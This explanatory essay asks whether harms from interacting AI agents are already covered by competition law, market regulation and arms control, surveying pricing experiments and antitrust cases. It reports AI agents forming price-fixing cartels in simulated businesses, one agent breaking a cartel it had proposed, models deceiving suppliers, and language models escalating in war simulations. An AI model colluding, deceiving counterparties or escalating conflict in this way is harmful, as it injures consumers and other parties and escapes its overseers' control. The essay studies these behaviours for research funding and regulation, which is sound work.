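# Are harms from interacting AI systems already covered by competition law, financial regulation and arms control?

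## What are interaction harms, and what would make them neglected?

An interaction harm arises from how several AI systems act on one another, even if each system does what its user asked. Examining any one of the systems alone would not reveal it. For example, two shops may each set prices with a program that works as intended, and their customers may still pay more than they would if the shops competed.

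The subject has drawn more attention as companies deploy AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, where they interact with agents working for others. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon communicate, negotiate and transact with one another, and says that most safety evaluations still look at models in isolation.

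Several of these harms, including price-fixing, market crashes and arms races, are older than AI, though software now causes them too. Public bodies already deal with each, so people who fund AI safety research might be paying for work that somebody else was going to do anyway.

### Prices, crashes and crises

Competing sellers' AIs can keep prices high. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents faced the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced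 AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Trading programs can all sell at once. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume ran at almost eight times its level at the same hour the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Competition pushes traders towards programs that act much faster than the people who supervise them, so falling prices can trigger more automatic selling, and prices can fall a long way before anyone steps in.

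The military example is more hypothetical. If two states each ask an AI system how to respond to the other's moves, each recommendation may be a defensible reply to the last one while the sequence moves the states closer to war. The evidence so far comes from simulations. Rivera and colleagues (2024), whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations. All five models they tested escalated in some form, even when the scenario began neutrally and peaceful options were available.

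Most AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an individual system to act on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves. Alignment does not resolve these cases, because none of them requires a system to malfunction. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable, aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together. In the pricing case, alignment may even contribute to the harm, because a program that faithfully serves a profit-seeking owner would tend to settle on high prices if they are profitable.

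### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents whose goals differ, but not completely, fail to cooperate and miss an outcome that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off.
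- Collusion: agents cooperate where other people need them to compete, as in a market.

The survey defines conflict broadly, to include lawsuits and overfishing as well as war. Its example of miscoordination is a small experiment on driving. The researchers trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

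Miscoordination should become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, and companies have a commercial reason to stop their own agents from getting in each other's way. Conflict and collusion could get worse as models become more capable, because these failures arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at achieving. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, makes the same judgement in its call for research proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (2025). It believes that the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives, and it is much less likely to rate work on fully cooperative settings as high in impact.

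Hammond and colleagues connect the 2010 crash with two of their seven "risk factors", the mechanisms through which failures come about, rather than listing it under miscoordination, conflict or collusion. The first is network effects, where a small change in a network of agents alters the behaviour of the whole. The second is destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops. They also suggest that such crashes could become much worse if a handful of AI models make the decisions behind many seemingly different agents. An Anthropic experiment provides some evidence on this point. Agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth all hit on much the same way of getting their own jobs through, and flooded the system. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

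Another risk factor, commitment and trust, matters a good deal for the question of neglect. An agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible if others believe the agent will follow through. Credible commitments allow bargains between parties that would otherwise distrust each other. For instance, an AI system might bind itself to erase confidential information after using it, which no human negotiator can reliably do. The same ability makes threats more effective. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data on payment. A commitment that nobody can revoke is also dangerous when it rests on a mistake. Their historical example is the Soviet "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch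 if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

It is obvious which officials are responsible for pricing, trading and war, but much less obvious who, if anyone, is responsible for stopping one company's AI agent from extorting another's.

### The organisations on the alignment side

There are two kinds of research on interaction harms. Alignment-funded work is paid for by funders and laboratories that aim to make advanced AI safe. Adjacent work is done by regulators, economists, lawyers and security scholars, and is relevant to the same harms but not aimed at advanced AI.

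On the alignment side, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, supports research on the skills AI systems need to promote cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, studies how to reduce conflict between powerful AI systems, partly through "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off. Among the AI laboratories, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the pricing game described above, and Google DeepMind took part in a June 2026 funding call for outside researchers with the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British public research agency.

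The group of people working on interaction harms is fairly small. Jesse Clifton, who led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, is listed as a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, and the foundation has helped fund the center's research on what makes AI models spiteful. The group's size doesn't prove that these harms are neglected, since that depends on how much related work exists and how well it applies to them.

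### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Funders in this area mostly choose between problems with a three-part test, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out in detail. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, credits the first version to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Scale is how much solving the problem would improve the world. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources, in money or people, already go to the problem.

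The three fit together as a product. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives it in roughly this form:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The intermediate units cancel, leaving the good done by the next dollar, given what others are already doing. This is the marginal value of the money, which is what a funder cares about. Neglectedness is the last term on the left. An extra million dollars doubles the resources of a field that has one million, but increases the resources of a field that has a billion by 0.1%.

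The percentage increase in a field's resources matters, rather than the dollar amount, because returns normally diminish. People take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective but less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. It thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. If so, a dollar does about a tenth as much in a field with ten times the money, given equal scale and tractability.

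This rule of thumb has exceptions. Some work yields little until it reaches a certain size. Neglect is also a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on those who would benefit. It is a warning if they stayed away because the problem is hopeless.

Work in related fields also makes neglectedness hard to judge, and for interaction harms this is probably the main difficulty. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, which is aimed at solving the problem, from indirect effort, which is aimed at something related. Its example is ageing, which few researchers try to prevent directly, though most of the progress on it probably comes from other biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and accounts for indirect effort under tractability, because doubling the direct effort solves less when others have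 already tried many of the promising approaches. This method is sound as long as the analyst makes that correction. Someone who counted only the safety grants on AI price-fixing would find few and overlook a century of competition law.

### The case that the work would happen anyway

The strongest sceptical argument is that existing institutions already work on these harms. Competition authorities investigate price-fixing. Market regulators watch automated trading, and exchanges halt it when prices move too sharply. Governments have decades of experience in negotiating over weapons, and US legislators have already taken up human oversight of nuclear decisions. These bodies have legal powers and permanent staff, and academic fields have grown up around them. The evidence on German petrol prices, for example, came from economists studying a market. A safety funder entering such a field would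 bring little money and little experience. Its grant would most likely produce a paper that would have appeared a year or two later anyway, using money that could have gone to a problem nobody else was going to work on.

The funders accept this principle. One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's three criteria for choosing research is "Is this work likely to be done anyway?", and its 2025 call explains that it tries not to fund work that would probably happen soon regardless. It gives commercially valuable research as an example of what it would be unlikely to support. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) says that market forces will take care of some problems with interacting agents, while others will "fall through the gaps". 80,000 Hours suggests checking whether markets, governments or other people who want to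 do good would solve a problem, but the funding announcement doesn't mention governments, which matter most for price-fixing, crashes and military escalation.

One reply is that a problem can receive plenty of attention while some of its solutions are neglected. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives nuclear war as an example. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing it, and only a small fraction of that amount goes to finding food sources that would survive a nuclear winter. Similarly, competition policy could be well staffed while hardly anyone works on, for example, detecting collusion between agents built on language models.

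The reply is fair, but comments under the post give reasons for caution. A commenter who works in biotechnology warned that when a solution looks neglected inside a busy field, there is more reason to suspect that people have deliberately passed it over. Another disputed the post's example of rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, saying that almost nothing in climate philanthropy has more funding. Outsiders can easily mistake their own unfamiliarity with a field for a gap in it, and alignment researchers are outsiders to antitrust, securities regulation and arms control.

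### Three meanings of "covered"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "covered", which can mean three things. It can mean that some body has the legal power to act against a harm, that the body has methods that work when AI systems cause the harm, or that the body actually uses its powers and methods. A harm is fully covered only when all three are true.

A regulator can easily have some of what it needs to address a harm, such as legal power or a way to detect it, and lack the rest. A competition authority that can fine firms for agreeing on prices may lack the power to act if two pricing agents reach high prices with no agreement between their owners. Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not yet reach some forms of AI collusion, and that it can be hard to attribute intent to a simple algorithm. Even if the law does apply, investigators who look for meetings and emails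 will find none, so they need another way to tell collusion from ordinary competition. An authority with a good statute and a good detection method may still never open a case, because it lacks staff or because other cases seem more urgent.

A method can work on AI without being designed for it. A trading halt stops a fall in prices whether people or programs are selling, and the exchange does not have to understand why. But an AI evaluation that certifies one model at a time, however sophisticated, cannot detect a harm that appears only when several models interact.

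How much a funder can achieve with a research grant depends on which of the three is missing. Closing a gap in legal power takes legislation, or a court willing to read an old statute broadly, and technical research can only inform that process. Closing a gap in practice mostly takes budget and political will. Research grants can help most when methods are missing, because somebody has to invent the test, monitoring tool or protocol, and people who understand advanced AI systems may be better placed to do so than the regulator's own staff. Even then, a tool for detecting extortion between AI agents does little good unless an authority, company or court has both the power and a reason to run it.

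## Do AI systems that set prices collude, and how?

Pricing agents leave different evidence depending on how they reach high prices. They may agree on a price floor in messages, or only watch one another's prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

### Why high prices can last

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 a unit. There are 100 buyers, who will pay up to 20 and always choose the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the buyers. In a single round, competition pushes the price down to about 10, because at any higher shared price either seller could take the whole market by charging slightly less.

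Sellers' incentives change when they compete repeatedly. If both sellers charge 20, each sells 50 units at a profit of 10 each and earns 500 a round. A seller that drops to 19.99 gets all 100 buyers and earns almost 1,000 in that round. But if the other seller responds by charging 10 from then on, neither earns anything afterwards.

The choice between 500 every round and almost 1,000 once depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Continued collusion is worth 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + …, which adds up to 500 ÷ (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth just under 1,000. Collusion therefore holds if 500 ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 1,000, so δ must be at least one half. For software that changes prices every day, the next round is only a day away, so δ is close to 1.

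Collusion is harder with more sellers. With four, each earns 250 a round at the high price but could get almost 1,000 by undercutting, so δ must be at least three quarters. The punishment can be temporary. With two sellers, two rounds at a price of 10 before returning to 20 are enough to deter undercutting if δ is at least about 0.62.

This arithmetic shows that a high price can last once the sellers have reached it. It doesn't explain how they reach it without talking to each other, and 20 is only one of many prices they could sustain this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether pricing programs reach a high price by themselves.

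### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early experiment. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price, usually charges the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another to improve its estimates. Their simulated buyers had varied tastes, so a small price cut attracted only some of a rival's customers. According to the abstract, which Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* reprints, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished undercutting for a limited time and then gradually returned to the high price, much as in the two-seller example. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, and when there were more sellers.

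Economists have argued since then about what this result means. Lee (2026) reviews the dispute in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Some studies found that apparent collusion can arise because the programs experiment too little to learn that undercutting pays. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the program's design, in particular on whether it learns from the profits it would have made at prices it didn't charge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, also take seriously the practical doubt that a business would have little reason to use a Q-learning program, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it.

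The German petrol study is evidence that something similar happens in real markets. Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. The 28% rise in margins appeared after both competitors in a local market had adopted the software, and Lee reports that margins did not rise when only one had. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too, so the pattern points to weaker competition. The study can't show how the programs arrived at the higher prices, because the economists had price data but not the programs.

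Other field studies point to more than one mechanism. Brown and MacKay found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, prices rise for all of them. Musolff found patterns in automated pricing on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion.

### Language models as price-setters

Large language models avoid the practical drawbacks of Q-learning because they come already trained and can cope with unfamiliar settings. Fish and colleagues put two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent received its own cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It wasn't told how demand worked or that its competitor was a program, and it couldn't send messages.

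The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned coordination. The first also reminded it not to undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each set, both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second. The first led to higher prices, some above the 1.92 a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

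The agents' notes point to a possible reason, since most of the sentences that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising against a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. This raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and notes that recommended undercutting lowered them by about as much. The experiment is good evidence that the written plans influence prices, but the effect is so small that something else must account for most of the gap.

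The evidence of punishment is weaker. Under the first set of instructions, when one agent cut its price by ten cents, the other's price was on average about one cent lower in the next round. Because prices adjusted slowly, a permanent ten-cent cut would eventually lower the other's price by about two cents. This pattern is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, as Fish and colleagues say, but in the two-seller example undercutting was unprofitable only because the price then collapsed. A two-cent response would hardly be enough to deter undercutting, although an average over ordinary price changes may understate the reaction to a large cut.

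Another of their tests fits the textbook account poorly. They told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should lower δ and make collusion harder to sustain. The average price was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it. The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often with the instruction, perhaps because any mention of the future made the models attend to it. The agents do not seem to weigh future losses against present gains in the way the formula assumes.

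In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Under the first set of instructions, prices averaged 1.79 and the agents earned about 43% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made. That is less than GPT-4 earned with the same instructions, but still well above the competitive level.

Telling an agent to obey competition law may not stop it from colluding. These agents were told to care only about profit, but *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a prompt that prohibited collusion, in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, the prohibition did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no. A few lines of instructions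 about lower prices selling more did have a large effect, but a shopkeeper would have no reason to suspect those lines in particular.

### Markets with several companies' models

In all these GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 markets, the competing sellers used the same model. Real competitors will often buy pricing tools from different suppliers. If tacit collusion requires each program to predict how the others will respond, a mixture of models should make collusion harder.

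Lee tested this with four sellers and four models: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each in its cheapest version. The sellers either all used the same model, used two models in equal numbers, or each used a different one. Each of the 11 combinations ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The sellers had a short instruction to maximise long-run profit and couldn't communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If the others charged the monopoly price, a seller could raise its profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its own price to 1.50.

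Lee measured the outcome with an index that Calvano and colleagues had introduced:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

0% means competitive profits and 100% means the profits of a perfect cartel. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds and the number of runs in which the sellers earned at least 60% of the cartel's extra profit.

| Models in the market | Share of cartel's extra profit | Average price | Runs at 60% or more, of 20 |
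|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 17 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 16 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 5 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 4 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 19 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 6 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 5 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 6 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 4 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 3 |

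Prices in the GPT-only market usually drifted above the monopoly level, so many buyers stopped buying, and those who remained were no better off than under a cartel. Profits alone make this market look competitive, so an authority that used high profits to detect collusion would miss this harm.

Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, and the most collusive market combined Gemini with Claude. *Institutional AI* also found, according to Lee, that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same one. The 2026 work therefore answers the objection that collusion needs identical agents. But Lee's market with one of each of the four models was close to competitive, with half of its runs near competitive profits, which suggests that greater variety among suppliers may protect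 buyers. The evidence on particular mixtures is weak, because none of the differences between the two-model markets and their single-model counterparts remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the four-model difference barely does.

In Lee's records, Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. From then on, sellers newly undercut by a competitor lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time if they were Gemini and 18% if they were Claude. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, so a sensible cartel would not have chosen that price.

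This looks more like inertia than deterrence. DeepSeek sellers profited from this inertia by charging 1.79 on average, while their Gemini competitors stayed at 1.85 and mostly did not close the gap. All the models were cheap and ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so stronger models might well behave differently. They could exploit a passive competitor more aggressively, which would push prices down, or learn to retaliate, which would keep prices up.

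### High prices without threats

In the two-seller example, only the threat of a price war keeps prices high. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) proved that prices close to a monopolist's can arise when neither seller's program contains a threat. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the problem this raises for regulators, who have traditionally relied on finding explicit collusion.

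The proof concerns two sellers who choose their programs in turn. The first uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over many rounds earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. Such an algorithm only learns what sells and cannot punish anyone. The second seller then looks for a pricing policy that does well against it.

In the market with a unit cost of 10, suppose the second seller charges 20 in half the rounds and 14 in the other half, at random, whatever the first seller does. If the first seller charges 13.99, it gets every buyer and earns about 400 a round. If it charges 19.99, it gets every buyer in half the rounds and averages about 500. The first seller's learning algorithm therefore settles on 19.99. The second seller sells to everyone in the rounds when it charges 14, and averages 200. Buyers pay about 17 on average for something that would cost them 10 under competition,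 even though the first seller's program is only learning from experience and the second's doesn't react to anything.

The theorem is much more general than this example. According to the abstract that Language Log reprints, it holds for any no-regret algorithm and for any policy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing would. Some pairs of threat-free strategies are stable, meaning that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. The main limitation is that the second seller has to choose its policy after the first has committed to an algorithm, while actual competitors may keep revising their software.

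The theorem does not explain Lee's results, because the agents there had mostly stopped adjusting their prices. But the theorem and Lee's results both weaken one natural test for collusion, which is to run a copy of the program, force a price cut and see whether the program retaliates. This test would flag Calvano's programs, but not a no-regret algorithm or, most of the time, Lee's Gemini and Claude agents, even though prices in those agents' markets were high.

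### Agents that can talk to each other

Collusion is easier when agents can communicate. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. This was ordinary cartel behaviour, and an investigator with access to the messages would recognise it.

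The version without direct messages is harder to interpret, because competing sellers of an identical product also end up at the same price without colluding. The more useful evidence is how far that price stayed above the wholesale cost of 10. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't report prices, profits or the number of runs. The similarity of the agents may have contributed, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice, but this doesn't always help them cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same moment and lowered their own rewards.

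The most realistic experiments come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. The models also have to find suppliers, negotiate and handle refunds, so these tests partly address the complaint that pricing experiments use oversimplified markets. In many of the games, the competing models also come from different developers.

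AI agents have repeatedly formed cartels in simulated businesses. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised one in which the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. But the next release, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and even after adjusting for that, it proposed coordination more than twice as often.

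A game in July shows how fragile these agreements can be. The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, the others agreed, and Sol at once cut its own price to $2.14. A Ukrainian report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the $2.14, and Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The one-cent cut won the market, as in the two-seller example, but Opus only matched it, so buyers still paid 64 cents a bottle more than the drinks had cost.

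The latest results are more encouraging. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. So a strong model told only to make money need not form a cartel, and developers may be able to reduce collusion from one version to the next. However, all three models still deceived their suppliers.

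These were only four games between three models, and they provide little evidence about tacit collusion. A model can turn down every invitation to fix prices and still settle on a high price by watching what its competitors charge. Opus 5.5 seems to have learned to recognise a cartel when another agent proposes one in writing, but in Lee's markets nobody proposed anything.

### What is still missing from the field

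The 2026 experiments do much less to answer the objection that there is little evidence from real markets. The studies of petrol stations and Amazon concern older software. Companies have begun to use language models in pricing. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs that are AI-related has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing.

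A faster-growing markup is not by itself evidence of collusion. The software may be better at working out what each customer will pay, or firms already gaining market power may have been more likely to buy it. The petrol study could rule out some of these explanations because it compared markets where one station had adopted the software with markets where both had. To repeat that comparison for language models, economists would need to know which sellers had adopted them and when. If Lee's results hold outside the laboratory, economists would also need to know which company's model each seller was using.

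## Does competition law reach collusion between AI systems?

Competition law mostly forbids agreements between competitors, not high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of a standard treatise on American antitrust law, explains that all three require an agreement between at least two independent actors. EU and UK law cover both agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement, for instance by telling each other what they plan to charge.

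Parallel pricing without contact is generally lawful. If one of a village's two petrol stations raises its price and the other sees the sign and follows, neither has broken the law, even if drivers end up paying what a cartel would charge. A practical reason is that a court can order companies to stop making agreements, but it can hardly order a seller to ignore its competitors' prices, which sellers also watch in competitive markets. Economists noticed the problem long before AI. Hovenkamp quotes Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote in 1941 that firms that learn from experience will sooner or later "act as though in combination with one another".

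The EU has a second provision, Article 102, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Several companies can hold such a position jointly, but holding it is not an offence, so an authority would have to prove both that they were jointly dominant and that they abused that dominance.

How far these rules reach depends on how the sellers' software arrives at a high price. The Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK regulator, uses four scenarios that the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke devised:

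- People agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement.
- Competitors use the same pricing provider, which passes information between them or recommends prices to all of them.
- Competitors run separate programs that react to one another predictably, which softens competition.
- AI systems told to maximise profit learn to keep prices high, although nobody intended it.

Competition law clearly applies to people who use software to run a cartel. In a 2016 British case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, and their use of pricing software to keep to the agreement made no legal difference. Most of the recent litigation is about pricing providers that competitors share.

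### RealPage

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents to landlords. Two of its products drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The US government sued in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the case. It claimed under Section 1 that the landlords had agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage and, separately, that they had agreed to use software designed to align their prices. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software also included rules, called guardrails, that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

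The two sides filed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data, with narrow exceptions.
- When RealPage trains its models, it may use such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force.
- The three existing models may not pick up geographic differences finer than those between states, and future models trained on nonpublic data may not pick up any below the national level.
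- Limits on how far a recommended rent can move must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject any recommendation.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage consented to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial, and the judgment is not an admission on any issue of fact or law. The company also agreed to follow the judgment's terms while the court considered whether to approve them.

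Critics doubt that these terms are enough. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked how they would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules for competing landlords, and how much "Owner Inputted Data" the software may still use. The second question is fair, because the judgment's definition of data banned from live recommendations excludes information that a landlord itself enters about a competitor's building. The government replied that the settlement fully resolves the problem, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). Several states are still pursuing their own claims. In separate private litigation, a federal court has approved nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

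For AI agents, the important limit of the RealPage terms is that they still let the company's software use public information, including competitors' asking rents. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents needed only this kind of information about their competitor to keep prices high, so the terms would have allowed everything the agents did.

### Agri Stats

The Agri Stats case shows that the law against information exchange applies with or without algorithms. Agri Stats collects figures on prices, costs and output directly from the accounting systems of American meat processors, and sends the processors detailed reports on one another. According to the complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), Agri Stats audited the figures so that no processor could mislead the others, and refused to sell the reports to restaurants and shops. An executive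 at the pork processor Smithfield summed up Agri Stats's consulting advice as "Just raise your price."

The government claimed that the exchange itself unreasonably restrained trade, not that the processors had all promised to charge a particular price. Under the settlement it announced in May 2026, Agri Stats must stop distributing sales reports and nonpublic prices, stop reporting most data by company or plant, and offer most of its remaining information to any domestic buyer on fair terms. The information must be at least 45 days old on average. The Justice Department will choose a monitor, subject to the court's approval. This case also ended without a trial or an admission.

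The two-seller example from the previous section helps show how old data affects collusion. Collusion there required a discount factor, δ, of at least one half, because a seller that undercut the other gained for only one round before the price collapsed. If the other seller learns of the cut only from a report that arrives k rounds later, the undercutting seller earns almost 1,000 in each of those k rounds, and collusion holds only if δ^k is at least one half. With daily prices and a 45-day delay, δ must be at least 0.985.

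That threshold is much higher, but a company that discounts its profits by 10% a year has a daily δ of about 0.9997, which is well above it. So delay alone would not deter patient companies from colluding. Removing the company-level figures probably matters more, because a processor that sees only an industry average can't tell which company cut its price, or whether any did.

### Two appeals courts and one software company

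Neither settlement tested the government's legal theory in an appeals court. Two appeals courts have ruled on similar claims by hotel guests, both about software from the company Cendyn, and they reached opposite results. Each court was deciding whether the guests' allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to go ahead.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a price-fixing claim against Las Vegas hotels. The hotels had licensed Cendyn's pricing software independently and didn't have to accept the prices it recommended, although they usually did. The court held that Section 1 requires a "causal link between a contested agreement and an anticompetitive restraint" (quoted in MLex, *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed*, 2025). Each hotel had an agreement with Cendyn, but nothing in those agreements restrained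 how it set its prices.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim, brought by guests against hotels in Atlantic City, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*. The guests alleged that the software processed each hotel's nonpublic data along with its competitors', as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The lower court had found no allegation in the complaint that the hotels' data were pooled. This was the first time a federal appeals court had let an algorithmic price-fixing claim go ahead, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), though the guests still have to prove their case.

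Lawyers disagree about how much the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, write that the two courts are arguably split, and note that the Supreme Court had declined to review the Las Vegas ruling earlier in the year. The rulings could also be consistent, if the pooling of confidential data explains their different outcomes.

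Hovenkamp thinks the Las Vegas ruling was "quite wrong". Antitrust law has long recognised "hub-and-spoke" cartels, in which each competitor agrees with a central organiser without talking to the others. A software company can be the hub even though it doesn't sell hotel rooms. If it only collects data and sends back averages, it runs an information exchange, which is often lawful, but getting its customers to commit to the prices it recommends makes it a price-fixing conspiracy.

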